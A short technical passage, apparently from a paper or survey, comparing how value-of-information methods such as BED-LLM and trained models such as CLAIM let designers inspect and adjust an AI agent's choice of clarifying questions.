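Training a model to ask questions leaves the designer without a score to inspect. BED-LLM produces a list of possible goals and an estimated gain for each question, so a designer can see that the list lacks allergies or that a predicted answer is wrong. A trained model produces only the question, although CLAIM's model also identifies the missing detail it is asking about, but doesn't estimate the value of the answer. The training reward can't serve as this score because calculating it requires the true goal. As with prompted choice, the agent also has no score to weigh against the burden of asking. If questions become more burdensome or mistakes more serious, a designer using the value of information can change one number, while a designer using a trained model may have to retrain it.
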